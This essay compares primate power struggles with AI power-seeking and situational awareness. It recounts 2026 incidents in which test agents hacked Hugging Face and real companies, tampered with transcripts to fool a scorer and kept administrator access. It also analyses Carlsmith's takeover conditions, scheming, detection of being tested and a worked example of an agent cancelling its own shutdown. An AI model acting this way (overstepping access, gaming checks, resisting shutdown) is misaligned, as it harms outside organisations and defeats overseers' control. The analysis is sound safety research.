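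In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the models in the study often wrote that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found causal evidence that this thought made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they suspected a test. In the 2026 incidents, the thought that it was all a test seems instead to have made bad behaviour more likely.

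### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Some tasks were impossible because the specified weakness did not allow a break-in. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

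OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some discovered that they could leave messages in a service they all used. METR, which evaluates AI agents, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board over five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model trained to be persistent, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

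The two main accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, and its explanation fits the order of events better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they had little need for an answer key. They worried that the scorer would read their transcripts, detect that they had not obtained the flag in the intended way, and fail them. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show how to get past this check.

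According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines during the attack, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. They also obtained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. This access did not give them a way to fool the scorer.

### What they took their situation to be

The agents knew that they were AI agents in an evaluation, and they acted on it. They had read the paper describing the benchmark and reasoned about what the scorer would see. Some teamed up with "exact duplicates", their term for agents working on the same task. An agent that had seen a flag by illegitimate means called itself "poisoned", because it expected the scorer to find the flag's first appearance in its transcript. Some agents warned newcomers not to look. Keeping track of their own position in this way is self-tracking.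 It also meets the condition that Berglund and colleagues call self-locating, because the agents applied general facts about tested models to their own case.

But the agents were wrong about the scorer. They had reasonably inferred from the benchmark's paper that it would check their transcripts, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI never implemented that check, so an agent could have submitted the flag it had generated and passed. The chimpanzees in the food contests had to work out what a dominant chimpanzee could not see, whereas these agents overestimated what the scorer checked. Hundreds of them attacked a company partly because of that mistake.

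They also seem to have thought about the scorer far more than about people. In the transcripts METR had, at least 20 per cent of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained altered entries, and as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer. The agents made no comparable effort to disguise their chain of thought, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI had logged them, and the investigators read them. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers.

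This could mean that the agents had nothing to hide from people, or that they did not expect people to look. METR suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, but says it does not know. More than 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. METR reports that agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical" but thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

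The investigation had serious limits. It mostly covered one week, and OpenAI could redact non-public material, although METR states that the report discloses any redaction important to its conclusions. The three investigators had more than 1,000 very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not question the model that carried out most of the attack. The broad findings about what the agents sought and believed are fairly secure because they rest on many explicit messages, but the percentages are less certain.

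### Four breaches during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. In every case the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it access. The prompts also did not specify which systems were off limits.

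| Model | What it was looking for | What it obtained | What it took its target to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The name of a user at a fictional company | Credentials and several hundred rows of data from a real company with a similar name | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A way into a fictional company | Access to a real security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
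| An internal research model | A flag on a machine that had shut down | Files and account access belonging to unrelated organisations | Other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A flag on a machine it had accidentally cut off | Administrator access to an outside system, and one person's private details | Part of the exercise |

All four correctly recognised that they were in a test but misjudged its boundaries. The benchmarks do not measure whether a model can tell where a test ends and real use begins, because they treat each transcript as either one or the other, and these runs were both. Opus 4.7 was right about more than the others because it recognised that the company was real, but it wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

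The July report says that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It does not say whether the models thought anyone was watching them. In September, Anthropic withdrew the stronger part of this account and conceded that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. It now describes two faults, recklessness and a bias towards interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue.

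### Recognising the real internet and acting on it

The case for bias is strongest for Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed the package. Early on, the model wrote that if the internet were real, this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the date as 2026.

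Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the run, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1 per cent of the time. It was therefore able to recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the run.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the fresh copies were asked a direct question and had not read the context in which the prompt ruled out internet access. Believing a prompt is also not in itself a sign of bias. A second experiment avoids much of this problem. The researchers returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the preceding output to make the internet look more clearly real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up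 from 11. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without the edit. Telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A user message reminding Mythos 5 to work only on the systems it named made the model stop 90 per cent of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time after three more turns. When asked about harm, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 27 per cent of answers if the researchers described the answer as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. The difference suggests some sensitivity to being watched, though Anthropic calls the effect small.

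The internal research model considered more carefully whether the internet was real. It tested this at length and wrongly concluded that the internet was a complete replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and ended its attack. In July, Anthropic described this as an encouraging sign. But when the researchers reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

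Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether access was permitted than on whether the company was real. It went on to interact with the company's systems in 69 per cent of reruns without extra evidence that the company was genuine, and in 67 per cent with it. A notice in the company's own output that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and a forceful message from the operator cut it to zero.

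When Anthropic replicated the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. This result could come from models that behave well whenever they face the real internet, or from models that have only become better at recognising simulations.

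### Access as a means and access as an end

The most innocent interpretation is that the agents did not know they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that OpenAI's models might not have considered their work cheating, and reported a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's later findings rule out Fortune's suggestion for many of the agents, but not the employee's view. The innocent interpretation fits the early Opus 4.6 best, because it never described its surroundings as simulated and almost never considered that its targets might be unrelated to the exercise.

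OpenAI attributes the attack to reward hacking, or earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so agents turned to the board mostly when they had failed to solve a task honestly. On this view, access to Hugging Face was only a step towards a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

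Seeking access to get a score is still power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, in which agents seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. In a small example, Mythos 5 needed an email address to register for the software registry. It thought it needed a phone number to get the address, so it tried to get money to buy a number, although nobody had given it a goal that involved money.

The agents on the message board also did things that trying to earn their own passing scores does not explain. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments and wrote, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." Others recruited agents that were running out of budget to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances. One recruiter argued that its target was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the result would save hundreds of others. This is a kind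 of power modelling, since the recruiter represented what each agent could contribute and what it had to lose. It was more explicit than anything on record from Arnhem.

The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own runs could suggest loyalty to the group, and METR reports a general inclination to help "peers". A habit learned in training would also explain it. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, and found that training had sometimes rewarded it for probing systems outside its task. This probing became more common during one of the training runs. An agent might therefore seek more access because doing so had earned rewards in training. But in their messages, the recruiters gave reasons specific to the situation, which a habit alone would not produce.

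Several observations suggest that the agents did not value access for its own sake. If they had, they would probably have kept it after it stopped helping with the task. Activity around Hugging Face fell when the attack produced nothing useful against the scorer, although many agents' runs also ended at about that time. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, and broke into an outside system only after a fault in the test software had blocked its attempt to quit. When Anthropic offered the internal research model a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

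One part of the record looks more like accumulating power. In late June, before the attack, an agent in OpenAI's test environment created a lasting user account in the service the agents shared. On 19 July, agents from a different model found code and key material that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control there. OpenAI does not say that anyone left this material for later agents to find. Control could therefore pass from earlier agents to later ones, whether or not any of them intended it.

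In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions its customers use. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting, though it does not show what the agents would do with a goal that needed more power. A direct test would let agents complete their task and then check whether they kept gaining access. METR could not run this test on the model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers no longer had access to the model either.

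## How much self-knowledge power-seeking needs, judged across the cases

Every agent in this table keeps track of its own position, but only the language-model agents of 2026 clearly knew what kind of thing they were.

| Agent | What it represents about others' power | Self-tracking | Metacognition or reflective self-knowledge | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees (Arnhem, Budongo, food contests) | Who is friends with whom, what a rival has seen, perhaps how a change of partner would shift rank | Its supporters, its recent opponents, whether others can see it | Some recognise themselves in mirrors and look for missing information; no test of reflective self-knowledge | Good for friendships and rivals' views; only observation for planned changes of alliance |
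| Chacma baboons | The rank order of females, probably grouped by family | Its rank, its family's quarrels, its standing with a recent aggressor | No response to face marks at a mirror | Good for rank, moderate for the mirror failure; little sign of using the knowledge to rise |
| White-faced capuchins | Who ranks high | Its friendships | Unclear results for capuchins | Weak for third-party knowledge, because simpler rules predict the same choices |
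| Macaques (several species) | Who is close to whom | Who has just attacked it | Rhesus macaques decline memory tests they would fail; most fail the mark test without training | Moderate, but from different species |
| Simulated monkeys in GrooFiWorld | A neighbour's dominance value | Its dominance value and anxiety | None | Certain, because the program is known; shows only what simple rules can produce |
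| Cicero | Rivals' likely moves, including joint ones | Its country, units and expected score | None in the planner's inputs | Strong, but only for a game |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | What the scorer could check, and what other agents could contribute | Its budget, and whether its transcript would give it away | Knew they were AI agents in an evaluation and acted on it | Good for their stated beliefs, weaker for what drove their actions |

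Researchers can test whether a language model applies facts about itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a test from the Situational Awareness Dataset in which the prompt tells AI systems to answer in German and gives everyone else a different instruction. A model passes if it answers in German. When researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to describe its situation, it inferred that it was in a study of AI self-awareness, which the prompt had not mentioned. Assistant training teaches models to call themselves AI, so a model could pass the language test with little more than that label. It would not know from the label how a shutdown or retraining would affect its aims.

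### The argument from primates, step by step

The argument that an AI could seek power without knowing its own situation has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Some primates pursue power competently.
2. Those primates lack reflective self-knowledge.
3. So the competent pursuit of power does not require reflective self-knowledge.
4. So an AI system could seek power without situational awareness.

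Premise 1 is well supported if "competently" refers to results. Yeroen put Nikkie in the alpha position and mated more than either rival for a year, and subordinate chimpanzees got fruit that a dominant would have taken. The premise is less well supported if it means that the animals planned these results using a model of who depends on whom. Researchers saw baboons use what they heard to gain an advantage in only one of the playback studies.

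Premise 2 has the opposite problem. The evidence of limited self-knowledge is strongest for baboons, which did not recognise themselves at Tsaobis, and weakest for chimpanzees, some of which do recognise themselves. Anyone who relies on Arnhem for premise 1 therefore has to defend premise 2 for chimpanzees. One defence is that a chimpanzee that looks into a tube before choosing it may know that it has not seen the food, but need not know why it wants food or what kind of animal it is. Nobody has found an ape that thinks about such things, but nobody has a good test for it either, so premise 2 is probably true but has not been properly tested in apes.

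Cicero satisfies both premises, because it outplayed people in a game about alliances and its planner had no information about how engineers had built or tested it. A critic could object that supply centres on a game board are not power, and its success isn't evidence of how a program would do outside the game. But within the game, Cicero's case doesn't have the uncertainty that ape studies have about what the animal privately knows.

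If both premises hold for the same agent, conclusion 3 follows, but only for contests like those the agent took part in. A subordinate's success with hidden fruit, for example, doesn't show what a plan lasting years would require.

Conclusion 4 does not follow from conclusion 3, because situational awareness is different from reflective self-knowledge. Situational awareness includes knowing how developers train, test and deploy models. For an AI system, these are facts about what others can do to it, so they are part of power modelling as much as self-knowledge. A chimpanzee can know a great deal about its rivals without knowing anything about its own nature, but an AI that knew nothing about how developers test and retrain models would lack knowledge of the people with the most power over it.

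### What the cases support

Every case in the table involves self-tracking, even the simulated monkeys, so the primates do not show that power-seeking can occur without self-representation. In general, whether an ally is worth having or a rival worth avoiding depends on which animal is choosing. Only the rule "ask the highest-ranking animal present" does not take this into account.

The cases support the claim that an agent can compete for rank, food, mates or territory without reflective self-knowledge. This evidence is fairly strong because it comes from very different agents. Chimpanzees might reflect on themselves more than their behaviour reveals, and Cicero's success might depend on the rules of the game, but neither doubt applies to both. Reflection could still help, as it may have helped Yeroen to choose his partner.

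The evidence does not support the further claim that an AI could disempower its overseers without such knowledge. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes local from global vulnerability. People are locally vulnerable if an AI could succeed at some limited misconduct but there is no serious risk that people would lose control altogether. They are globally vulnerable if failing to control AI systems could lead to that loss of control permanently. The Arnhem struggles were local by this standard, and the 2026 breaches appear to have been too.

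However, how much self-knowledge a contest requires depends on whether the overseers' methods work by examining or changing the agent, not just on the contest's scale. Luit's rivals at Arnhem could not retrain him, but developers can retrain an AI. Carlsmith's example of local vulnerability is an AI that manipulates its own training so that developers cannot change its values. It could do this without being able to escape or take over anything, but it would need to know a lot about itself.

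### Carlsmith's conditions for seeking a takeover

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith sets out what an AI would need in order to try to take over the world. He counts an AI as trying only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over. He also assumes that the choice is rational by the AI's own standards and that the AI estimates its chances reasonably accurately. The same conditions apply, with small changes, to lesser forms of power-seeking such as interfering with a shutdown.

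| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agentic planning capability | The AI can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out |
| Planning-driven behaviour | This planning produces what the AI does in the case at hand |
| Adequate execution coherence | The AI does not later abandon or undermine its plan |
| Takeover-inclusive search | The AI considers a plan that involves taking over |
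| Consequentialism | The AI cares, at least in part, about bringing about some outcome |
| Adequate temporal horizon | The AI cares about a future distant enough for it to take over and use the power |
| Takeover-favouring incentives | Its best takeover plan looks better to it than its best alternative |

The top four are conditions on agency, and strategic and situational awareness are part of takeover-inclusive search. The AI must "know enough about the world to recognize the paths to takeover" and see what it could gain from them. This is a reason to require knowledge of the world, but it makes self-knowledge necessary only where a path to power depends on facts about the AI itself.

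In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith gave a similar reason for worrying less about models without situational awareness. He argued that they know very little about the world, which makes them worse at gaining power strategically or hiding their motives. His argument assumes that a model ignorant of itself will be ignorant of much else. In a footnote, he imagines an exception, a model that wants something like reward but thinks it is a giraffe.

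A less extreme case than the giraffe may already have existed. Berglund and colleagues believed that base models of GPT-3's generation did not know they were language models, even though their training text included papers about language models. They thought larger models could plausibly learn this from reading alone, because knowing what kind of model it was would make a model's picture of the world more accurate. If so, an AI could for a time know a lot about the world while knowing little about itself, but this gap would tend to close as models improved. Much of it had already closed in the agents of 2026.

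Self-knowledge also matters for two conditions where Carlsmith does not mention it. The first is execution coherence. A long plan depends on what the AI will do later, so coherence is at risk if the AI does not know that developers may retrain it or that it will lose its memory between sessions. The second is incentives, which depend on the AI's chance of success. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who is considering hacking her company's payment system and thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it. To estimate this sensibly, she would have to know whether the system's records could be traced to her. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made a similar mistake when they overestimated what the scorer would check in their transcripts.

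An AI could meet the awareness condition and still not seek power. In a forum discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, one commenter suggested that developers could consistently give low reward to models that consider plans to seek power, so that even very capable planners might never consider them. Carlsmith had raised the same possibility in 2021 but thought it would be difficult, because the planner would have to keep passing over an option it was well placed to notice. Another commenter quoted a critic who argued that toddlers and toads would also achieve more of their goals with more power, but that this does not mean they will try to disempower humanity. Carlsmith accepted that the discussion of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of his 2021 report. Awareness of the paths to power may therefore be necessary for a planned takeover, but it does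 not reliably predict whether an AI will attempt one.

### An agent that does not know the shutdown concerns it

An invented example shows where a plan can break without self-locating knowledge. An AI agent has 10,000 files to convert and converts 1,000 an hour, starting at noon. It reads a notice that operators will stop every program on machine 14 at six o'clock. It has administrator rights and could cancel the shutdown, but this would take half an hour, which costs it 500 files' worth of work. To reach the decision to cancel, it would reason as follows:

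1. My goal is to convert all the files.
2. The shutdown will stop every program on machine 14, and a stopped program converts nothing.
3. So a program on machine 14 with my goal would do better to cancel the shutdown.
4. I am running on machine 14.
5. So I should cancel the shutdown.

If the agent is on machine 14 and does nothing, it will be 4,000 files short at six o'clock. Let q be the probability it gives to step 4. Cancelling gains it 4,000 × q files on average and loses it 500, so cancelling is worthwhile if q is above 12.5 per cent. An agent that knows where it is running has a q of 1 and cancels, while one that never connects the notice with itself acts as if q were zero and keeps working until the operators stop it. The second agent may understand shutdowns perfectly and could answer Carlsmith's question about what would happen if *a program* tried to stop people from turning it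 off, but it would not apply the answer to itself.

Such a model would need to know only that this program runs on machine 14, which it could learn by running a simple command. It would not need to know that it is a neural network or how it was trained. The hard part may be thinking to ask, as it was for the amnesiac Brad Pitt.

In a harder version of the Pangolin chatbot experiment, Berglund and colleagues named only the company that made the chatbot, so the models had to combine two facts they had learned separately. They had to do this without writing out any reasoning, and they succeeded only partly. Agents that can write out their reasoning should find this easier, but they also leave a record that people can read.

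An agent could also resist the shutdown without step 4. Suppose it wants the files converted, no matter who does it. It sees that program 4471 is converting them and that the shutdown would stop program 4471, so it cancels the shutdown without realising that it *is* program 4471. Self-locating knowledge is therefore not strictly necessary even here, but without it the agent's success depends on luck. If the agent noticed that program 4471 was using most of the machine's memory, it might stop that program to speed up its own work, and so shut itself down.

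The agent needs much more knowledge if the operators are careful. Suppose they post fake shutdown notices during testing and retrain any agent that interferes. An agent that cancels every shutdown would fail the test. To pass it and still cancel real shutdowns, the agent would have to know that developers run such tests, recognise whether a notice was a test, and realise that it was the agent they would retrain for interfering. These are the three parts of Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness.

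*Scheming AIs* includes a toy example with the same structure, which Carlsmith takes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Developers train a robot to go to place A, but in the long run it wants to go to place B. It goes to A during training so that they will not change its goal, then goes to B once they no longer can. The plan makes sense only if the robot knows that training can change its goal. Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that nobody had seen this kind of scheming arise naturally. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, notes at least one later report of a model that gave strategic answers to influence its own training.

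This helps to settle how far Hadshar's claim about successful power-seeking applies. Hadshar adds that situational awareness seems to be a precondition for deceptive alignment, the robot's strategy. *Lessons from a Chimp* says only that it may help a model deceive people about its abilities. Cicero misled people without any knowledge of itself, so deception in general does not require self-knowledge. Passing a safety test by pretending does seem to require some, unless the model passes by accident.

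Whether an AI needs to know about tests to disempower its overseers depends on how they defend themselves and how strong the AI is. If they test their systems and respond to what they find, an AI that does not know about the tests will probably reveal itself too early. This knowledge matters much less if they do not test, or if the AI is strong enough that it does not need to hide. The AI would still need strategic awareness to recognise its opportunity, and enough self-tracking to know which actions it could take.

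### Habits that need no plan

The examples so far assume an agent that plans, but an AI might also gain power through habits that training has rewarded, such as looking for passwords whenever something blocks its way. Such an AI would not need to understand what power is for or know anything about itself. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its main model for probing systems outside its task. The simulated monkeys in GrooFiWorld formed coalitions without any plan.

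In an OpenAI experiment that Carlsmith described in 2021, two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. Rewards depended only on whether the seekers could see the hiders, so neither team was directly rewarded for touching the objects. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. In another version, seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, and hiders learned to lock every box and ramp. Carlsmith thought it unclear how much planning these agents did. A habit that earned reward is enough to explain why they seized the objects.

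The usual reply is that such habits fail in new situations. Carlsmith contrasts the reflex of pulling a hand away from a hot stove with planning a trip, where a person can change the plan if a flight is cancelled. The hide-and-seek agents countered each new tactic after further training, so their success does not show that they could have countered it when they first met it. If overseers changed an AI's access controls, a habit of trying one kind of password would stop working, but an AI that could plan and understood why it wanted access could look for another way in.

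This reply works well against narrow habits but less well against broad ones. A model trained on thousands of different tasks might learn to try something else whenever it is blocked, and that habit would still work after many changes of lock. Carlsmith himself doubts that habits and plans can be cleanly separated, because all complex thought is made of simpler steps. A researcher Hadshar interviewed also said it was very hard to tell real goal-directedness from learned heuristics in current systems.

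One way to tell them apart would be to make extra access harmful to the task, for example by deducting points for every system an agent enters, and to say so clearly in the instructions. An agent acting from habit would tend to keep collecting access, while one that wanted access only to complete the task would stop.

On Carlsmith's definition, an AI that gained power only by habit would not be trying to take over, because it would not choose its actions in order to gain power. It could still do real damage. But an AI that doesn't know it is being tested has no reason to behave differently during a test, so a test that reproduces the situation that triggers the habit should reveal it before anyone relies on the system.

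## Where the comparison between primates and trained AI fails

Primates may be a poor guide to why an AI would seek power. They also differ from language models in how they learn about power, the setting in which they compete and the kind of evidence available about them. Some of these differences make the comparison overstate the risk from AI, and others make it understate the risk.

### Whether an AI would want power

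In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people expect AI to want power because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our primate ancestors because clever animals could win rank and leave more offspring. But intelligence, like horns, only helps an animal get what it wants. Zador and LeCun argue that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, and that because AI systems have not undergone it, they would serve whatever goals people set for them.

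LeCun later added that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have a drive to dominate similar to ours, because they also live in hierarchies. In February 2026 he told a conference that machines will want domination only "if we hardwire it into them" (ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence*). If he is right, comparing AI to the Arnhem chimpanzees overstates the risk. Luit and Nikkie wanted the top rank without anyone giving them a reason to, but a much cleverer AI might not want anything like it.

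Primates do suggest that ambition and self-knowledge are separate. Orangutans recognise themselves in mirrors and live mostly alone, while baboons, which apparently don't recognise themselves, live in groups ordered by rank. But orangutans don't show that a clever animal without a drive to dominate would not seek power. Zador and LeCun themselves mention that male orangutans sometimes fight over females. An animal that lives mostly alone also has little to gain from ruling others, so it might not seek rank even if it acted purely on calculated self-interest.

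The main reply to Zador and LeCun comes from instrumental convergence. In an online exchange that followed their article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and it has a button that disables the person. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee, and the person will switch it off with probability p. If it leaves the person alone, it can expect 1 − p points. If pressing the button loses it no points and always works, it can expect 1 point by pressing it, so it should do so however small p is, even without a survival instinct or a desire for power.

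LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to leave out safeguards. In the example, designers could take away k points for pressing the button, so the robot should press it only if p, its chance of being switched off, is greater than k. With k at 0.5, a robot that saw a 1 per cent chance of this would leave the person alone. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that designers would have to add too many such exceptions one by one. Zador pointed out that a real robot would risk retaliation, much as Luit's strength led his two rivals to join forces. Russell replied that pressing the button is the best choice in his example, which is true but doesn't show how often real tasks resemble the example. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner complained that the participants should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy,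 or that an AI learns to seek it.

LeCun also claimed that subgoals adopted as a means to something else drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, since OpenAI attributes it to agents whose only goal was a passing score. He was more convincing when he said that a coffee robot has no reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. But some goals have no end point, such as another participant's example of making as much money as possible on the stock market. A male chimpanzee's ambitions probably don't extend beyond his community, so the comparison with primates could lead us to underestimate how far an AI with an open-ended goal would go.

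The convergence argument applies only to systems that act on final goals of their own. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler says he thinks developers can build very capable systems that respond to requests without having such goals. He adds that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI would become dangerous, while he needs only to show that some designs would not. His argument can show that safe designs are possible, but not that companies will build them. OpenAI, for example, had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be persistent.

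LeCun also argues that the smartest people are not the ones who want to rule. In an interview with Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, he faced the objection that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. He replied that many very intelligent people, including himself, have no desire to be anyone's boss. That describes the typical clever person but doesn't answer the objection, because if companies run many AI systems and only a few seek power, those few could still end up with most of it. AI systems lack an evolved drive to dominate, so comparing them with primates leads us to overestimate how common ambition would be among them, but the ambitious ones could still be dangerous.

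### Selection by breeders and selection in the wild

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks disputes the assumption that AI systems do not evolve. He argued in 2023 that AI systems competing in a market would meet the three conditions for natural selection: they would differ from one another, their differences would affect how many copies they leave, and the copies would resemble their originals. Selection usually produces selfish animals, so he expects it to produce selfish AI.

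In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich think the important question is who controls reproduction. Developers decide which AI systems to build, release and copy, so these systems are domesticated, and market competition gives no obvious advantage to selfish ones. An AI that copied itself without supervision and competed with others for money and computing power would be feral. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of such competition could produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

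A domesticated AI system is not necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. Competition can make a technology safer, as it did for airlines, whose passengers and regulators demanded safety. But customers also want AI agents that don't give up, and a persistent agent may try to get around access restrictions as it would any other obstacle.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry take the danger more seriously in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". Boudry explains in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because an AI could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design,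 while animals must wait for useful mutations. They want people to keep complete control over how AI systems reproduce.

Baboons and chimpanzees evolved in the wild, so comparing AI to them probably leads us to overestimate how selfish a domesticated AI would be and underestimate how quickly a feral one could become selfish. The agents of 2026 got out of their test environments, but OpenAI and Anthropic still controlled selection by deciding which models to train next.

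But breeders can select only for what they observe. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people trained to grab a ball by rewarding attempts that looked right. It learned to move between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to hold the ball. They also cite an experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. These evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them and stopped the unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ended. They didn't need to understand what a test was. So even an AI that acts from habit might behave differently under test, if some detail of the test triggers a different habit.

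Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a slightly selfish AI could work out what its developers select for and hide its selfishness. They reply that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a good answer to the claim that selection alone creates selfish AI, but it does not rule out a motive from another source, such as Russell's kind of reasoning, and they set instrumental convergence aside in their paper. They also doubt that selfishness could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The digital organisms suggest that it could build up unnoticed if developers relied on a test that the systems could recognise, though a company has far more ways to examine a model.

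### How training could make power an end in itself

Training might instil a desire for power even if nobody intended it. On his website, TurnTrout, Turner argues for this in steps:

1. People will set up AI systems to finish tasks reliably on their own.
2. Training will strengthen whatever behaviour finishes those tasks.
3. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money or computing power.
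4. The AI will therefore often succeed by gaining power.
5. Training will reward it each time.
6. The tendency that grows stronger will probably be to gain power for the AI itself, and not only for the user.

He compares this with flattery in chatbots. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and because people tend to approve of flattery, the chatbots also learn to flatter.

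Step 6 is the weakest, because training that rewards an agent for getting money for its user may teach it only to get money for its user. However, Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned to pursue a means as if it were the goal. Researchers rewarded the agent for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they later supplied more keys than boxes, the agent went on collecting keys it could not use. The environment was very simple, and hoarding keys is a long way from wanting control over people, but the result makes step 6 more plausible.

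Evolution may have produced primates' desire for rank in a similar way. Rank was useful because it brought food and mates, and a male that wanted rank for its own sake would have benefited without understanding why. If Turner is right, training could make AI want power for its own sake, as selection may have made primates want rank, and chimpanzees would be a better guide to AI's motives than LeCun thinks.

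Turner gives a mild example and a dangerous one. In the first, an AI regularly reserves a little more computing power than it needs and skims some of its user's earnings into its own Bitcoin wallet. In the second, it pays to run a copy of itself elsewhere in case something happens to the original, and explains that this will help it serve the user. The second AI might sincerely believe that it shares its user's aims, and might not notice that it keeps finding reasons to take more. Like a chimpanzee that protects his rank without knowing why he wants it, it would understand its own vulnerability in detail but have little insight into its motives. Its honest answers about those motives would be wrong, so it would be hard to discover them by questioning it.

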